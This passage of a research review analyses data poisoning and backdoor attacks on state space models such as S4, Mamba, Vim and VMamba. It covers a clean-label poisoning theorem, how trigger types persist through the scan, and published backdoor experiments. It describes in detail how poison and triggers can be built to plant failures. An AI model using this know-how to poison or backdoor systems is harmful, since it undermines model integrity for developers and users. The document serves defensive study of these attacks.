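The teacher in the theorem has two state entries, with factors 1 and 0. After reading a 1, it outputs d at that step and 1 at every later step, so the input's effect never fades. The student has d state entries, where d is at least eight. Every b_j and c_j is fixed at 1, and training changes only the factors a_j. The student matches the teacher exactly when one factor is 1 and the rest are 0.

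The original training set is a single sequence, a 1 followed by zeros, whose length κ is an odd number of at least 7. The poison is a sequence of the same length with its only 1 in the second-to-last place. The teacher labels both sequences 1. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for any error tolerance and any test length of at least κ + 2, there is a set of starting points from which:

- training on the original sequence alone reaches zero loss, and the generalisation error stays within the tolerance;
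- training on both sequences also reaches zero loss, but the generalisation error is at least the smaller of 0.1 and (1 − 0.6^(1/(κ−1))) / (9d).

The proof uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The guaranteed error is small. With eight entries and sequences of seven numbers, the lower bound is about 0.001, compared with a correct response of 1, though the actual error can be much larger.

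### How one example changes what grows

Take that smallest case, and write S1 for the sum of the eight factors and S6 for the sum of their sixth powers. The loss on the original sequence is (1 − S6)². Adding the poison changes it to the average of (1 − S6)² and (1 − S1)². Gradient flow then changes each factor at these rates:

original sequence only: 12 (1 − S6) a_j^5

both sequences: 6 (1 − S6) a_j^5 + (1 − S1)

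When the model trains on the original sequence alone, each factor grows at a rate proportional to the fifth power of its size, so a factor twice as large grows 32 times as fast. If the factors start near zero, the largest reaches 1 while the others have barely grown. Slutzky and colleagues call this greedy low-rank learning, and it suits a teacher that needs only one long-lasting entry.

The poison adds a term that is the same for every factor, and near zero this term is far larger than any fifth power. All eight factors rise together to about 1/8, and by then the largest one's relative lead has almost disappeared. This is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall. When the factors separate again, two that are nearly equal can grow together.

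For example, let the first factor start at 0.001, the second just one ten-billionth below it, and the other six at 0.0005. Without the poison, the first factor ends at 1.00 and the second at 0.04, while the others hardly change. With the poison, the first two both end at about 0.89 and the other six at −0.13. The outputs after a single 1 are then:

| Steps since the 1 | Teacher | Student, original sequence | Student, both sequences |
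|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The poisoned student's output is correct after one step and after six, the only two delays in its training data. Its output is wrong in between, and it later loses a signal that the teacher keeps forever.

The proof depends on the near-tie at the start. Two factors that start exactly equal stay equal, so neither can reach 1, but an exact tie also fails without the poison. The theorem therefore uses starting points very close to a tie. Without the poison, the tiny lead is enough for one factor to reach 1. With the poison, the student follows almost the same path as if its factors had started tied. The hard part is showing that the two paths stay close near the saddle point, where small differences grow exponentially. The proof does this with a result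 from dynamical systems theory that makes a linear approximation accurate enough to bound how long the student stays there.

The theorem also depends on very sparse data. If the training set included a third correctly labelled sequence, with its 1 in the third-to-last place, fitting it would require the squares of the factors to add up to 1. The squares and the sixth powers can both add up to 1 only if one factor is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and fitting the poison rules out −1. Any student that fits all three sequences is therefore an exact copy of the teacher. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues use a more general version of this argument, in which matching the teacher at enough delays determines the whole response.

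### Experiments with and without the special examples

Slutzky and colleagues tested three setups: the theorem's setting, a layer in which all the weights are trained, and a layer followed by a small non-linear network. "Special" sequences have relatively large numbers near the end. On the scale below, a model that always outputs zero scores 1. Each figure is an average over four random seeds.

| Setting | Training length | Error without special sequences | Error with them |
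|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem's setting | 7 | 0.0013 | 0.050 |
| Theorem's setting | 9 | 0.0073 | 0.035 |
| All weights trained | 6 | 0.19 | 16.6 |
| All weights trained | 10 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Layer inside a network | 6 | 0.0016 | 0.055 |
| Layer inside a network | 10 | 0.047 | 0.089 |

The errors in the theorem's setting look smaller than they are because they are divided by the teacher's largest output. That output is 10 in the shorter test, so 0.050 means an error of about 0.5 in a response that should be 1. The damage is proportionally smaller with longer sequences, although the students in those runs also had larger hidden states. Inside a network, for example, the error rose 33-fold at length 6 but less than doubled at length 10.

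These tests used few poisoned sequences, but they made up at least half of the training set, with ten poisoned and eight ordinary sequences for the layer alone and 20 of each inside the network. The ordinary sequences were unusual too, with non-zero numbers only in the first two of six positions, or the first seven of ten. Real data would rarely end in so many zeros. The researchers also started the two largest factors almost equal, about 0.000000015 apart in the shorter test of the theorem.

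In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained S4, a state space model without Mamba's input-dependent selection, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added 500, 2,500 or 5,000 subtly altered images, with their labels unchanged, to 45,000 originals. They chose the alterations by gradient matching, which searches for image changes that will push the model's weights, during training, towards misclassifying particular test images. Nearly all the added noise was in the last 3% of each sequence.

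With 500 altered images, the number of targets the model classified correctly fell from seven out of ten to one. With 2,500 or 5,000, it fell from eight or nine to zero. Tests with 20 targets gave similar results, except with 500 altered images, where the number started at only five and fell to two.

This experiment shows that S4 is vulnerable to targeted poisoning with correct labels, but it is weak evidence for the mechanism in the theorem. All the trained models kept at least 72% accuracy on their training and validation data, so generalisation did not collapse. Slutzky and colleagues report no comparison with noise placed elsewhere in the sequence, and they acknowledge that the noise could have had a different pattern.

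### Damage without a trigger

The theorem's poison makes the student give wrong outputs on ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any input after training. Unlike a clean-label backdoor, it plants no trigger that the attacker could use to turn the failure on and off or to choose the wrong answer. The S4 attack targets particular images, but it leaves them unaltered, so it also has no trigger that would work on other images.

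Unlike a backdoor, general damage shows up on clean inputs if the test covers the conditions where the model fails. Here, the test must measure the response at delays missing from the training data. In the worked example, testing a delay of two steps would be enough to expose the problem.

It may also affect how much poison an attacker needs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* suggests that clean data counteracts poison that shifts a language model's behaviour broadly, but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. That would explain why the share of poisoned data mattered in the post's attack, while the number of poisoned documents mattered for the gibberish backdoor. This is only a conjecture, but it fits the worked example, where adding one more ordinary sequence rules out the wrong solution.

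### How far the result reaches towards Mamba

Neither the proofs nor the experiments include a selective model. In slides for the NeurIPS conference in November 2025, Slutzky and colleagues list practical defences and the analysis of Mamba as future work. They believe the weakness extends well beyond their tests, though no experiment on Mamba yet supports this. They also warn that an attacker could add such examples to public data used for fine-tuning language models.

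The wrong solution in the worked example needs negative factors, so it couldn't occur in the same form in Mamba, whose factors always lie between 0 and 1. If no factor is negative and all the input and output weights are 1, only an exact copy of the teacher fits both sequences. Mamba isn't immune, though, because its input and output weights can be negative and vary with the token, which allows other wrong solutions. The rotations in Mamba-3 could also imitate a negative factor.

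Mamba also doesn't start with factors near zero. Slutzky and colleagues name this gap between their theory and modern initialisation as a limitation. It could matter a great deal, because Yu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* that initialisation biases these models towards slowly varying signals and that conventional training doesn't alter this bias.

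In *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics*, Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse a model closer to Mamba, with one simplified layer and an input-dependent gate. They point out that the model of Slutzky and colleagues has no such gate. In one of their tasks, the label depends on which of two patterns appears more often in the sequence. They prove that gradient descent trains the gate to favour the relevant pattern, and that the number of examples needed for their guarantee grows as 1/g², where g is the average gap between the two patterns' shares of the tokens.

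The paper doesn't study poisoning, but its formula suggests an attack that uses correctly labelled data. Adding sequences with very narrow majorities would shrink g, and halving g would quadruple the number of examples the guarantee requires. This would weaken the guarantee, but training might still succeed with fewer examples than it requires.

The learning rate alone can make a linear recurrent network fail on long sequences, so such a failure isn't by itself evidence of poisoning. In *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization*, Kamber and Parhi (2026) trained these networks on the same data from the same starting weights and changed only the learning rate. The networks were large enough that every solution with the lowest possible loss gave the same responses within the training length. At the two smallest learning rates compared, 0.016 and 0.017, the networks predicted longer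 sequences almost as well as the best possible predictor. At larger rates, the curvature of the loss came to hover around the limit for stable steps, and every run failed beyond the training length. Kamber and Parhi also show that Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 language models predict text substantially worse beyond their training length of 2,048 tokens. To attribute such a failure to particular examples, an investigator would have to retrain the model without them, keeping the other settings the same.

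## What the scan does to different kinds of trigger

The bright pixel in the digit experiment is the simplest kind of trigger, and it has drawbacks for an attacker. A person may notice it, cropping may remove it, and a defence that searches for one recurring pattern may find it. Other kinds of trigger avoid some of these problems. Each reaches a state space layer as a different signal:

| Trigger | Why an attacker would use it | What it becomes in a sequence of tokens |
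|---|---|---|
| Local patch | Easy to add, and can be a real sticker | A strong change to one token or a few |
| Blended image | Faint, and doesn't depend on one spot | A weak change to every token, the same in every image |
| Warping | Bends the picture slightly, so there is no added pattern to notice | A change that depends on the picture and vanishes in flat areas |
| Sample-specific noise | Differs between images, so there is no common pattern to search for | A weak change to every token, different in every image |
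| Frequency pattern | Hard to see, and covers the whole image | A weak change that can rise and fall along the sequence |
| Inserted word | Exact and easy to add | One token or a few, at one position |
| Sentence style | Reads naturally | A pattern across many tokens, with no single token that gives it away |

Lee and colleagues tested all five kinds of image trigger on Vim. They also tested their own, a pattern of slightly altered single pixels with one-pixel gaps between them, repeated in every patch. *StepTrigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors in walking robots, lists rare tokens, phrases, syntactic structures and hidden instruction patterns as text triggers.

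The table describes the tokens as they enter the first layer. Vim's projection from patch to token is linear, so a pattern added to the pixels becomes a vector added to the token. Sample-specific noise adds a different vector for each image, so the model must learn to detect the noise before a later scan can accumulate the result.

### How much of a signal reaches the end

Unrolling the state update shows what happens to a signal after the scan has written it. Starting from an empty state:

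h_1 = B̄_1 x_1

h_2 = Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + B̄_2 x_2

h_3 = Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1 + Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + B̄_3 x_3

By step N, the scan has multiplied a signal written at step i by Ā_(i+1) × Ā_(i+2) × … × Ā_N, and this product is the signal's retention.

If a single channel has one number in its state, a constant step size and a decay of 0.1 per step, every Ā is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Signal strength here means the amount the scan writes into the state.

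- A patch trigger writes 1 at a single step, 50 steps before the end. What remains is e^(−5), or 0.0067.
- A weak trigger writes 0.1 at every step. The state settles near 0.1 / (1 − 0.905), or about 1.05.
- The same weak trigger changes sign at every step. The state now settles near 0.1 / (1 + 0.905) in size, or about 0.05.

The steady weak trigger ends up about 156 times as strong as the patch trigger, but it writes a total of 19.6 over Vim's 196 patches, while the patch trigger writes only 1. If the attacker instead divides a total of 1 evenly over the 196 steps, the state ends at 0.054. A patch trigger within 29 steps of the end leaves a larger value than that.

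Averaged over all 196 positions, a patch trigger would also leave 0.054, because the update is linear once the step sizes are fixed. So for the same total signal, spreading a trigger out protects the attacker from a bad position but gives up the benefit of a good one.

### The forget-gate argument

Wu and Zhang use this kind of reasoning to explain why earlier triggers had limited success on vision Mamba models. A patch trigger makes a large but brief change to the state, and Ā, which they call the forget gate, soon shrinks it. They say "there is nothing to forget" with their own trigger, a faint pattern across the whole image, because the scan writes a little of it at every step.

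The arithmetic supports their claim if the trigger keeps pushing the state in the same direction, but their trigger may not do that. They build it from random noise, restricted to the image frequencies that most affect the model's predictions, so its effect can vary in sign from patch to patch. If the signs in the worked example were random, the state would typically end at about 0.23, well below 1.05.

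Their equation also adds the trigger to each token but leaves Ā, B and Δ unchanged. In Mamba all three depend on the token, so a trigger in every patch can change how fast the layer's state decays. If it raised the decay rate from 0.1 to 0.11 per step, the share of ordinary content surviving 50 steps would fall from 0.67% to 0.41%. A spread-out trigger might therefore work partly by making the model lose ordinary image content faster.

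The experiments don't settle the matter. The same attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on MambaOut and the convolutional network ResNet-18, neither of which has a hidden state in which the trigger could persist. Wu and Zhang also don't report a run that combines their hidden-state loss term with a patch trigger. Such a run would show how much of the success comes from spreading the trigger out.

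Lee and colleagues found that on ImageNet, a patch trigger in the corner of the image worked far better in Vim, which has the scan, than in MambaOut, which doesn't. If the scan mainly weakened local triggers, Vim should have been harder to attack. They suggest that the scan's memory instead helps the model link a trigger to the patches around it. However, Vim and MambaOut differ in other ways, including how long the researchers fine-tuned them.

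### Recency bias

There is better evidence that state space models favour recent tokens in general. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines a token's influence as the size of the derivative of a later output with respect to that token, and proves that within one layer this influence is at most a constant times e^(−κd), where d is the distance between the two positions. The rate κ is proportional to log(1/A_max), where A_max is the largest value of Ā at any step.

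The theorem covers Mamba because the proof allows Ā to depend on the input, but it doesn't guarantee fast forgetting. If A_max is 0.9999, as much as 98% of a signal could survive 196 steps.

In practice, the influence fell roughly exponentially with distance in Mamba language models of several sizes, both before and during training. In a test that asked models to retrieve false statements planted in long documents, Mamba-Codestral-7B did better when the statement was near the end, while Mistral-7B, a transformer, did about equally well wherever it was.

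Wang and colleagues then tested the effect of corrupting early or late tokens. They turned each CIFAR-10 photograph into a sequence of 1,024 pixels, put a class token at the end, and trained small three-layer models on clean images. At test time they replaced some pixels with random noise. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 10. H3 is an older state space model.

| Pixels replaced | Mamba | H3 | Transformer |
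|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 65.4 | 58.0 |
| First 32 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 44.7 |
| 32 in the middle | 51.5 | 60.3 | 49.8 |
| Last 32 | 12.6 | 56.9 | 53.5 |
| First 96 | 64.7 | 65.0 | 37.0 |
| Last 96 | 9.8 | 47.7 | 43.1 |

Noise in the last row of pixels almost destroyed Mamba's accuracy, while noise in the first row hardly affected it. The transformer was most sensitive to noise at the beginning.

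Corrupting the middle row also lowered Mamba's accuracy by 16 percentage points, even though that row lies at least 480 steps before the class token. With a fixed decay of 0.1 per step, its influence would have been far too small to notice, so the trained model must have kept or relayed some information for much longer than the worked example allows.

Wang and colleagues also pasted pixels from an image of a chosen class over the beginning or end of other images. The state space models predicted the chosen class far more often when the pasted pixels came at the end. The paper calls this weakness a backdoor, but the researchers changed no training data, so this report treats the altered images as adversarial inputs. Poisoned training, unlike ordinary training, rewards a model for retaining the trigger. Recency bias makes an early trigger harder to learn, but training might still overcome this.

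### How training can protect a trigger

Mamba computes the step size from the token, so a model can learn to write a trigger strongly into its state. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) show in *Beyond State Capacity* how much a few step sizes can matter. They gave two Mamba-2 language models a name, then a long phonebook, and asked for that person's number. The models often failed, even though the name came first. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

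The researchers then ran the prompt without the extra word, but for only about ten tokens of the phone number they copied in the step sizes from the run that had it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the prompt with the word. Copying in the opposite direction removed the benefit. Multiplying those tokens' step sizes by a constant could bring accuracy close to 100% or close to zero.

A trigger such as a rare word or a distinctive patch resembles the marked entry in the phonebook test, because the model can recognise it without relating it to anything earlier. In that test, a simple classifier could tell a marked entry from the others after one or two layers, but needed nearly ten for an unmarked one. A backdoored model could therefore plausibly adjust its step sizes early enough to store this kind of trigger. Sentence style should be harder, because the model has to combine several words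 to recognise it. These are predictions, since the experiment did not include a backdoor.

Writing a trigger more strongly into the state can make up for only a limited distance between the trigger and the readout. In the worked example, doubling the amount written offsets about seven steps of decay. To survive over longer distances, a trigger needs to be followed by a long run of near-zero step sizes, which *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) calls a "preserve corridor". If the average step size between a signal and the readout stays above some fixed positive value, the signal fades exponentially with distance.

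Some parts of a trained model retain information over many steps. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) tested Falcon Mamba 7B by giving it lists of short statements and asking about one of them. Recall was better for statements at the beginning and end of the list than for those in the middle. The researchers identified channels in which more than 70% of the state numbers retained at least 70% of their content from the first step to the end of the list, and found them concentrated in a few layers. Disrupting these channels at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while disrupting the same number of random channels had little effect.

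The text after a trigger may matter too. Airlangga and colleagues found that the model's recall of the middle of a list was worse when every statement used the same verb, and they attribute this to larger step sizes. So an inserted word might fade faster if the text after it is repetitive rather than varied.

A model may also retain old content despite having a forget gate. *SurgicalMamba* (2026), a paper on recognising the stages of an operation from video, describes earlier work in which Mamba-2 failed to learn to discard old content. The training sequences were short relative to the size of the state, so the model could do well without forgetting.

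Changes meant to improve memory could also help a local trigger. Wang and colleagues set Ā to 1 for one number in each channel's state, so that it never decays, and to 0 for another. In a four-layer Mamba, this raised average accuracy on a recall test from 71.6% to 93.4%. A patch trigger written into the number that never decays would survive at full strength, but so would everything else the scan wrote there.

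### Scan direction and readout

The forget-gate argument assumes that the model takes its answer from the state after the last token. Vim doesn't. According to Wang and colleagues, it puts the class token in the middle of the sequence, where the forward scan reaches it from one side and the backward scan from the other. VMamba averages over all positions at the end. The worked example gives very different results under these arrangements:

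| Readout | Patch trigger 50 steps before the end | Patch trigger at the last step | Weak trigger at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| State after the last token, one forward scan | 0.0067 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Class token in the middle, two scans added | 0.0082 | 0.00006 | 1.90 |
| Average over all positions, one forward scan | 0.053 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

These figures assume 196 patches and the same fixed decay throughout. Moving the class token to the middle changes the last patch from the best place for a trigger to one of the worst. If the model averages across positions instead, the last patch is the worst place, because only one position contains any trace of the trigger.

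Averaging also removes most of the advantage that the forget gate gave to a spread-out trigger. The weak trigger's effect is now about 19 times that of the patch placed 50 steps before the end, close to the 19.6-fold difference in how much they write in total. If the model also scans backward and averages both scans, the patch trigger's effect ranges only from 0.059 at either end to 0.107 in the middle.

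Vim's skip connections weaken the argument further, because they can keep information about a trigger at its own position even after it has faded from the scan's state. An averaging readout can use that information directly. With a class token, scans still have to move the information there, but they can do so over several layers, and each layer can amplify what the previous one moved. Lee and colleagues put their patch trigger in a corner, at least 85 steps from a class token in the middle. A single scan with a decay of 0.1 would keep 0.02% of the trigger's signal over that distance, yet on ImageNet the attack worked almost every time.

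Tests on VMamba suggest that the last patches don't dominate its predictions. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) removed more and more pixels along a scan direction, so the patches at the end lost the most. A model that relied heavily on the end of the scan should have done badly, but VMamba and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, handled this better than the transformers they tested.

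In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) attacked each of the 196 patch positions in turn and found VMamba most vulnerable near the centre. They suggest this is because its scans generally finish there, but VMamba's four scan paths end at the edges of the image. A simpler explanation seems to be that photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

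Du and colleagues also compared removing whole patches with removing the same number of pixels scattered over the image. Scattered removal hurt VMamba more, by up to 30 or 40 percentage points, which they attribute to small errors accumulating in the hidden state. Their comparison with Swin, a transformer with no hidden state, weakens the support this result gives the forget-gate argument. Swin coped better than VMamba with missing patches and worse with scattered pixels, so spreading the damage out hurt Swin even more than it hurt VMamba.

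### Frequency in the image and along the scan

The alternating trigger in the worked example almost cancels out. Relatedly, Wang and colleagues prove that, in continuous time, an S4 layer is a low-pass filter if the entries of A are negative, which means it weakens fast changes more than slow ones. In the worked example, a signal of strength 0.1 makes the state swing by about 0.65 in each direction when it completes a cycle every 50 steps, 0.23 when it does so every 14 steps, and 0.07 every four steps.

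These are frequencies along the scan, which can differ greatly from frequencies in the image. Vim's patches are 16 pixels wide, so a pattern that repeats every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels looks identical in every patch. Lee and colleagues' pixel trigger is such a pattern, so the scan receives its very fine detail as a constant signal.

Broader stripes can have the opposite effect. Smooth vertical stripes that repeat every 32 pixels have opposite signs in neighbouring patches along each row, so a row-by-row scan receives an alternating signal and the state stays near 0.05. If the attacker turns the stripes by 90 degrees, all 14 patches in a row have the same sign, and the state swings by about 0.64. VMamba's vertical paths, however, would respond strongly to the vertical stripes.

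Fine detail inside an image patch affects the token before any scan begins, so the scan can't filter it out as a rapid change. This helps explain a result that otherwise seems to contradict the low-pass theorem. Malik and colleagues limited adversarial changes to either low or high image frequencies. VMamba's accuracy stayed above 90% under quite strong low-frequency changes but fell quickly under high-frequency ones, as did the other models' accuracy.

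Real Mamba layers may not fully cancel an alternating trigger. The input matrix B depends on the token, so the amount written to the state contains a term quadratic in the trigger, which is the same for both signs. A non-linear step can also turn both signs into a single signal that stripes are present, which the next scan can accumulate.

### The same triggers under attention and convolution

An attention layer can read a patch trigger or an inserted word equally well at any distance, but the trigger has to compete with the other tokens. Among 197 tokens with equal scores, each gets 0.5% of the attention, and the trigger needs a score 5.3 higher than all the others to get half. Horbatko calls the loss from this competition dilution, and it grows much more slowly than forgetting. If the sequence and the distance to the trigger both become ten times longer, evenly spread attention gives the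 trigger a tenth of its former weight. In a scan with fixed decay, the retention is raised to the tenth power, so a retention of 0.0067 falls to about 2 × 10^(−22).

A blended image affects attention differently because every token carries part of it, so attention doesn't have to single out any particular token. Lee and colleagues summarise earlier work that found attention makes vision transformers more vulnerable to patch triggers than to blended ones.

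Convolutional filters can detect more than compact patches. Fine stripes and noise don't cancel out, because a filter's weights can alternate in sign to match them. Local filters can also detect warping, which changes edges and textures across the picture. The short convolution in a Mamba block is less suited to detecting sentence style, because the pattern may extend beyond the few words the convolution covers.

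### Predictions that experiments could test

If forgetting in the scan limits backdoors, a patch trigger's success in Vim should depend on its distance from the class token along the scan. The class token comes after patch 98, at the end of the seventh row. The best positions should be the right end of row seven and the left end of row eight, although they are on opposite sides of the image, and the worst should be the top-left and bottom-right corners. Comparing these four positions avoids the problem that photographs have their subject in the centre, because all four are at the edge. Success should differ much less between them in a model that averages over positions. The poisoning rate would have to be low, since a high one could bring the success rate close to 100% at every position and hide the differences.

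An experimenter could test the effect of spreading a trigger by keeping its total strength fixed and dividing it among 1, 14 or 196 patches. If the forget gate is responsible, spreading should help when the single patch is far from the readout and hurt when it is close. If spreading helps just as much in MambaOut, the forget gate isn't the reason.

Stripes that repeat every 32 pixels would test the effect of frequency. In Vim, they should need fewer poisoned images when they are horizontal than when they are vertical. VMamba should show little difference, because it scans along both rows and columns. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels should work about equally well in Vim in either orientation. If Vim learns all of these patterns equally easily, its early layers are probably detecting the stripes before the scan can cancel them.

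The method that Yarden and colleagues used on phonebooks could show whether a backdoored model protects its trigger. An experimenter would run an input that contains the trigger, but replace the step sizes at the trigger token with those from the same input without the trigger. If the attack then fails, the model depends on writing the trigger strongly into its state. If the attack fails only after the experimenter also replaces the step sizes of the later tokens, the model has learned to keep those tokens from overwriting the trigger.

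## Backdoor experiments on vision Mamba models

Three research groups have planted backdoors in Mamba-based image classifiers, and their results seem to contradict each other. Lee and colleagues conclude that the state space part makes a model easier to attack. *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks* (Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra, 2025) reports that VMamba was the least susceptible of the architectures compared. Wu and Zhang report success rates above 98% on every model they tried, with or without a state space part. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group set up its tests.

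### Vim against MambaOut

Lee and colleagues used three image classification datasets to compare Vim with DeiT (a vision transformer), ResNet18 (a convolutional network) and MambaOut, whose blocks resemble Vim's without the state space part. The attacks they tried on CIFAR-10 had an average success rate of 91.5% on ResNet18, 71.1% on Vim, 62.3% on DeiT and 43.0% on MambaOut. They describe Vim as about as robust as vision transformers and more robust than convolutional networks except MambaOut.

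These averages are weak evidence about the effect of state space layers, because ResNet18 and MambaOut both lack them and are at opposite ends of the ranking. Vim's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also low, and a model that learns ordinary images poorly may also fail to learn a subtle trigger. In Wu and Zhang's tests without a backdoor, ResNet18 reached 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and Vim reached 88.0%. ResNet18 may appear more vulnerable partly because it learns more from the dataset's 50,000 small photographs, including the triggers.

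The claim about the state space part rests mainly on a narrower comparison on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the official pretrained "tiny" versions of Vim and MambaOut on poisoned data. In one test, 2% of the images had a patch in the corner. In another, 1% had a cartoon blended faintly over the whole image. The table also includes their own trigger, which repeats single altered pixels in every image patch. All figures are percentages.

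| Trigger | Vim, clean accuracy | Vim, attack success | MambaOut, clean accuracy | MambaOut, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | – | 78.8 | – |
| Corner patch | 75.1 | 99.2 | 78.5 | 35.3 |
| Blended picture | 76.4 | 86.4 | 78.7 | 73.3 |
| Pixels in every patch | 77.1 | 97.9 | 78.7 | 98.3 |

The corner patch produces a large gap of 64 percentage points. Lee and colleagues credit the scan's memory, and also suggest that scanning along the image makes it easier to combine the pieces of a blended trigger. However, the gap for the blended picture is only 13 points.

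Vim trained on the poisoned data for three epochs and MambaOut for ten. The poisoned 2% of ImageNet is about 25,600 images, so Vim processed a poisoned image about 77,000 times and MambaOut about 256,000 times. More exposure should normally make a backdoor stronger, so the difference in epochs alone would have favoured the attack on MambaOut. Lee and colleagues take Vim's short training as a further sign that it learns triggers quickly.

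However, how much fine-tuning changes a model depends on more than the number of epochs. With the corner patch, Vim lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and MambaOut lost 0.3. This suggests that fine-tuning moved Vim's weights further from their pretrained values, perhaps because of a larger effective learning rate. The learning rate strongly affected how many poisoned examples GPT-3.5-turbo needed, and it could matter here too. But Vim learned the trigger with pixels in every patch almost perfectly while losing only 0.2 points, so a backdoor in Vim doesn't require that much disruption.

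The last row of the table is the main problem for the general claim. MambaOut learned the repeated pixels slightly better than Vim did, so it has no general resistance to backdoors. ResNet-18 reached 99.2% with the same trigger, so Vim had the lowest success rate of the three, although the differences are too small to mean much. On CIFAR-10, Wu and Zhang list a similar figure for this trigger on MambaOut, 97.9%, while MambaOut's average in the original study was 43.0%, because such an average depends heavily on which attacks are included.

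The evidence supports only the claim that, under these training settings, a single corner patch worked much better on Vim than on MambaOut. The state space component is one of several possible causes. Vim keeps the same 14-by-14 grid of patches throughout and classifies from a class token, whereas MambaOut follows ConvNeXt in gradually coarsening its grid and averaging over all positions at the end. Averaging could dilute a single corner patch while leaving a pattern that covers the whole image at full strength, which would fit the MambaOut results. But the readout is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because ResNet-18 averages over positions too, and attackers have easily trained convolutional networks to respond to small patches.

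It would be better to remove the scan from Vim itself and keep the rest of the model. But without the scan, only the short convolution would carry information from the patches to the class token, and it reaches just a few positions, so the model would fail at the ordinary task as well. An experimenter could avoid this by giving both versions an averaging readout, then training them on the same poisoned images until they reach similar clean accuracy. If the version with the scan still learned the corner patch much more easily over several random seeds, the claim would have good support.

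### The trigger in every patch

Lee and colleagues designed their repeated-pixel trigger to survive defences that drop or shuffle parts of the image. They report that it still had a high success rate when they poisoned only 0.3% of the training data.

A 0.3% poisoning rate means 150 images on CIFAR-10 and about 3,800 on ImageNet, so how impressive the result is depends on the dataset. The ImageNet figure is many times the 50 or so images that Chen and colleagues used against face recognition in 2017. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did in the language-model experiments, an attack at 0.3% is much harder on CIFAR-10. Varying the percentage on one dataset changes both the number and the share, so it can't show which matters more for Vim. Adding clean images while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed would.

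A substantially revised version of the study, *BadVim*, appeared at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Its abstract reports a success rate above 97% with 0.3% of the data poisoned, but for a different method from the repeated pixels of 2024. The two results are easy to confuse because the older trigger's result on Vim with ImageNet was 97.9%. Wu and Zhang's attack, BadViM, is unrelated despite its name.

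### VMamba and the QR triggers

Nagaonkar and colleagues compared VMamba with a vision transformer, ResNet and MLP-Mixer, which processes image patches with ordinary fully connected layers. They found VMamba the least susceptible to existing attacks and designed two triggers to attack it more effectively. Both use the QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of two simpler ones. One trigger, S-QRDBA, involves swapping rows, columns or both. The other, W-QRDBA, has an adjustable setting called α. They describe both triggers as visually imperceptible.

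In the main ImageNet test of S-QRDBA, the attacker wants the model to classify warplanes as speedboats. Nagaonkar and colleagues varied the number of rows and columns they swapped, with these success rates in per cent:

| Rows and columns swapped | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | VMamba | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 46.8 | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| 100 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 54.0 | 49.2 | 40.0 |
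| 150 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 78.8 | 40.0 | 80.8 |

VMamba had the lowest rate only in the last row. With 80 or 100 swaps, MLP-Mixer was harder to attack than VMamba. The two convolutional networks were the easiest to attack in every row, which matches the CIFAR-10 averages for ResNet18 and Vim in the other study.

The other four architectures became easier to attack as the number of swaps increased, whereas VMamba's attack success rate rose by nine points and then fell back to 40%. VMamba may be unable to learn the stronger version of the trigger, but chance could also explain much of this difference, given how much the random seed alone changed the results for software agents.

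The accuracy figures also appear noisy. For each test, Nagaonkar and colleagues list an accuracy that appears to belong to the model without a backdoor. The number of swaps shouldn't affect this accuracy, but the vision transformer's was 77.8%, 73.9% and 85.7% in the three tests. If results can vary by about 12 points for no obvious reason, the transformer's lead of five to seven points over VMamba in the first two rows means little. Its 39-point lead in the last row is harder to attribute to noise.

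The attack on VMamba was not very stealthy either. The poisoned model's accuracy was 74% to 76%, compared with 87% to 90% without the backdoor. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect would notice the loss.

If state space layers in general were resistant, other Mamba-based models should give similar results. Nagaonkar and colleagues tested two of them, Mamba-in-Mamba and EfficientVMamba. In a version of the attack with three source classes (warplanes, computers and bedrooms, all to be classified as speedboats), 100 swaps gave these success rates:

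- ResNet-50: 89.8%
- ResNet-18: 78%
- Mamba-in-Mamba: 78%
- EfficientVMamba: 76.2%
- Vision transformer: 71.2%
- MLP-Mixer: 60%
- VMamba: 58%

VMamba is again the least vulnerable model, but the other two Mamba-based models are as vulnerable as ResNet-18 or slightly less so, and both are more vulnerable than the transformer. A selective scan alone therefore doesn't explain VMamba's resistance in this test.

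Existing attacks had limited success on Mamba-in-Mamba and EfficientVMamba. With warplanes as the only source class, a patch trigger worked on 27% and 35% of images, respectively. Warping worked on 37% and 35%, and an attack that adds a reflection to the picture worked on 50% and 40%. W-QRDBA reached 69% and 60% at its strongest setting, but at its weakest it was no better than most of the older attacks, at 30.4% and 35%.

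### Aligning hidden states

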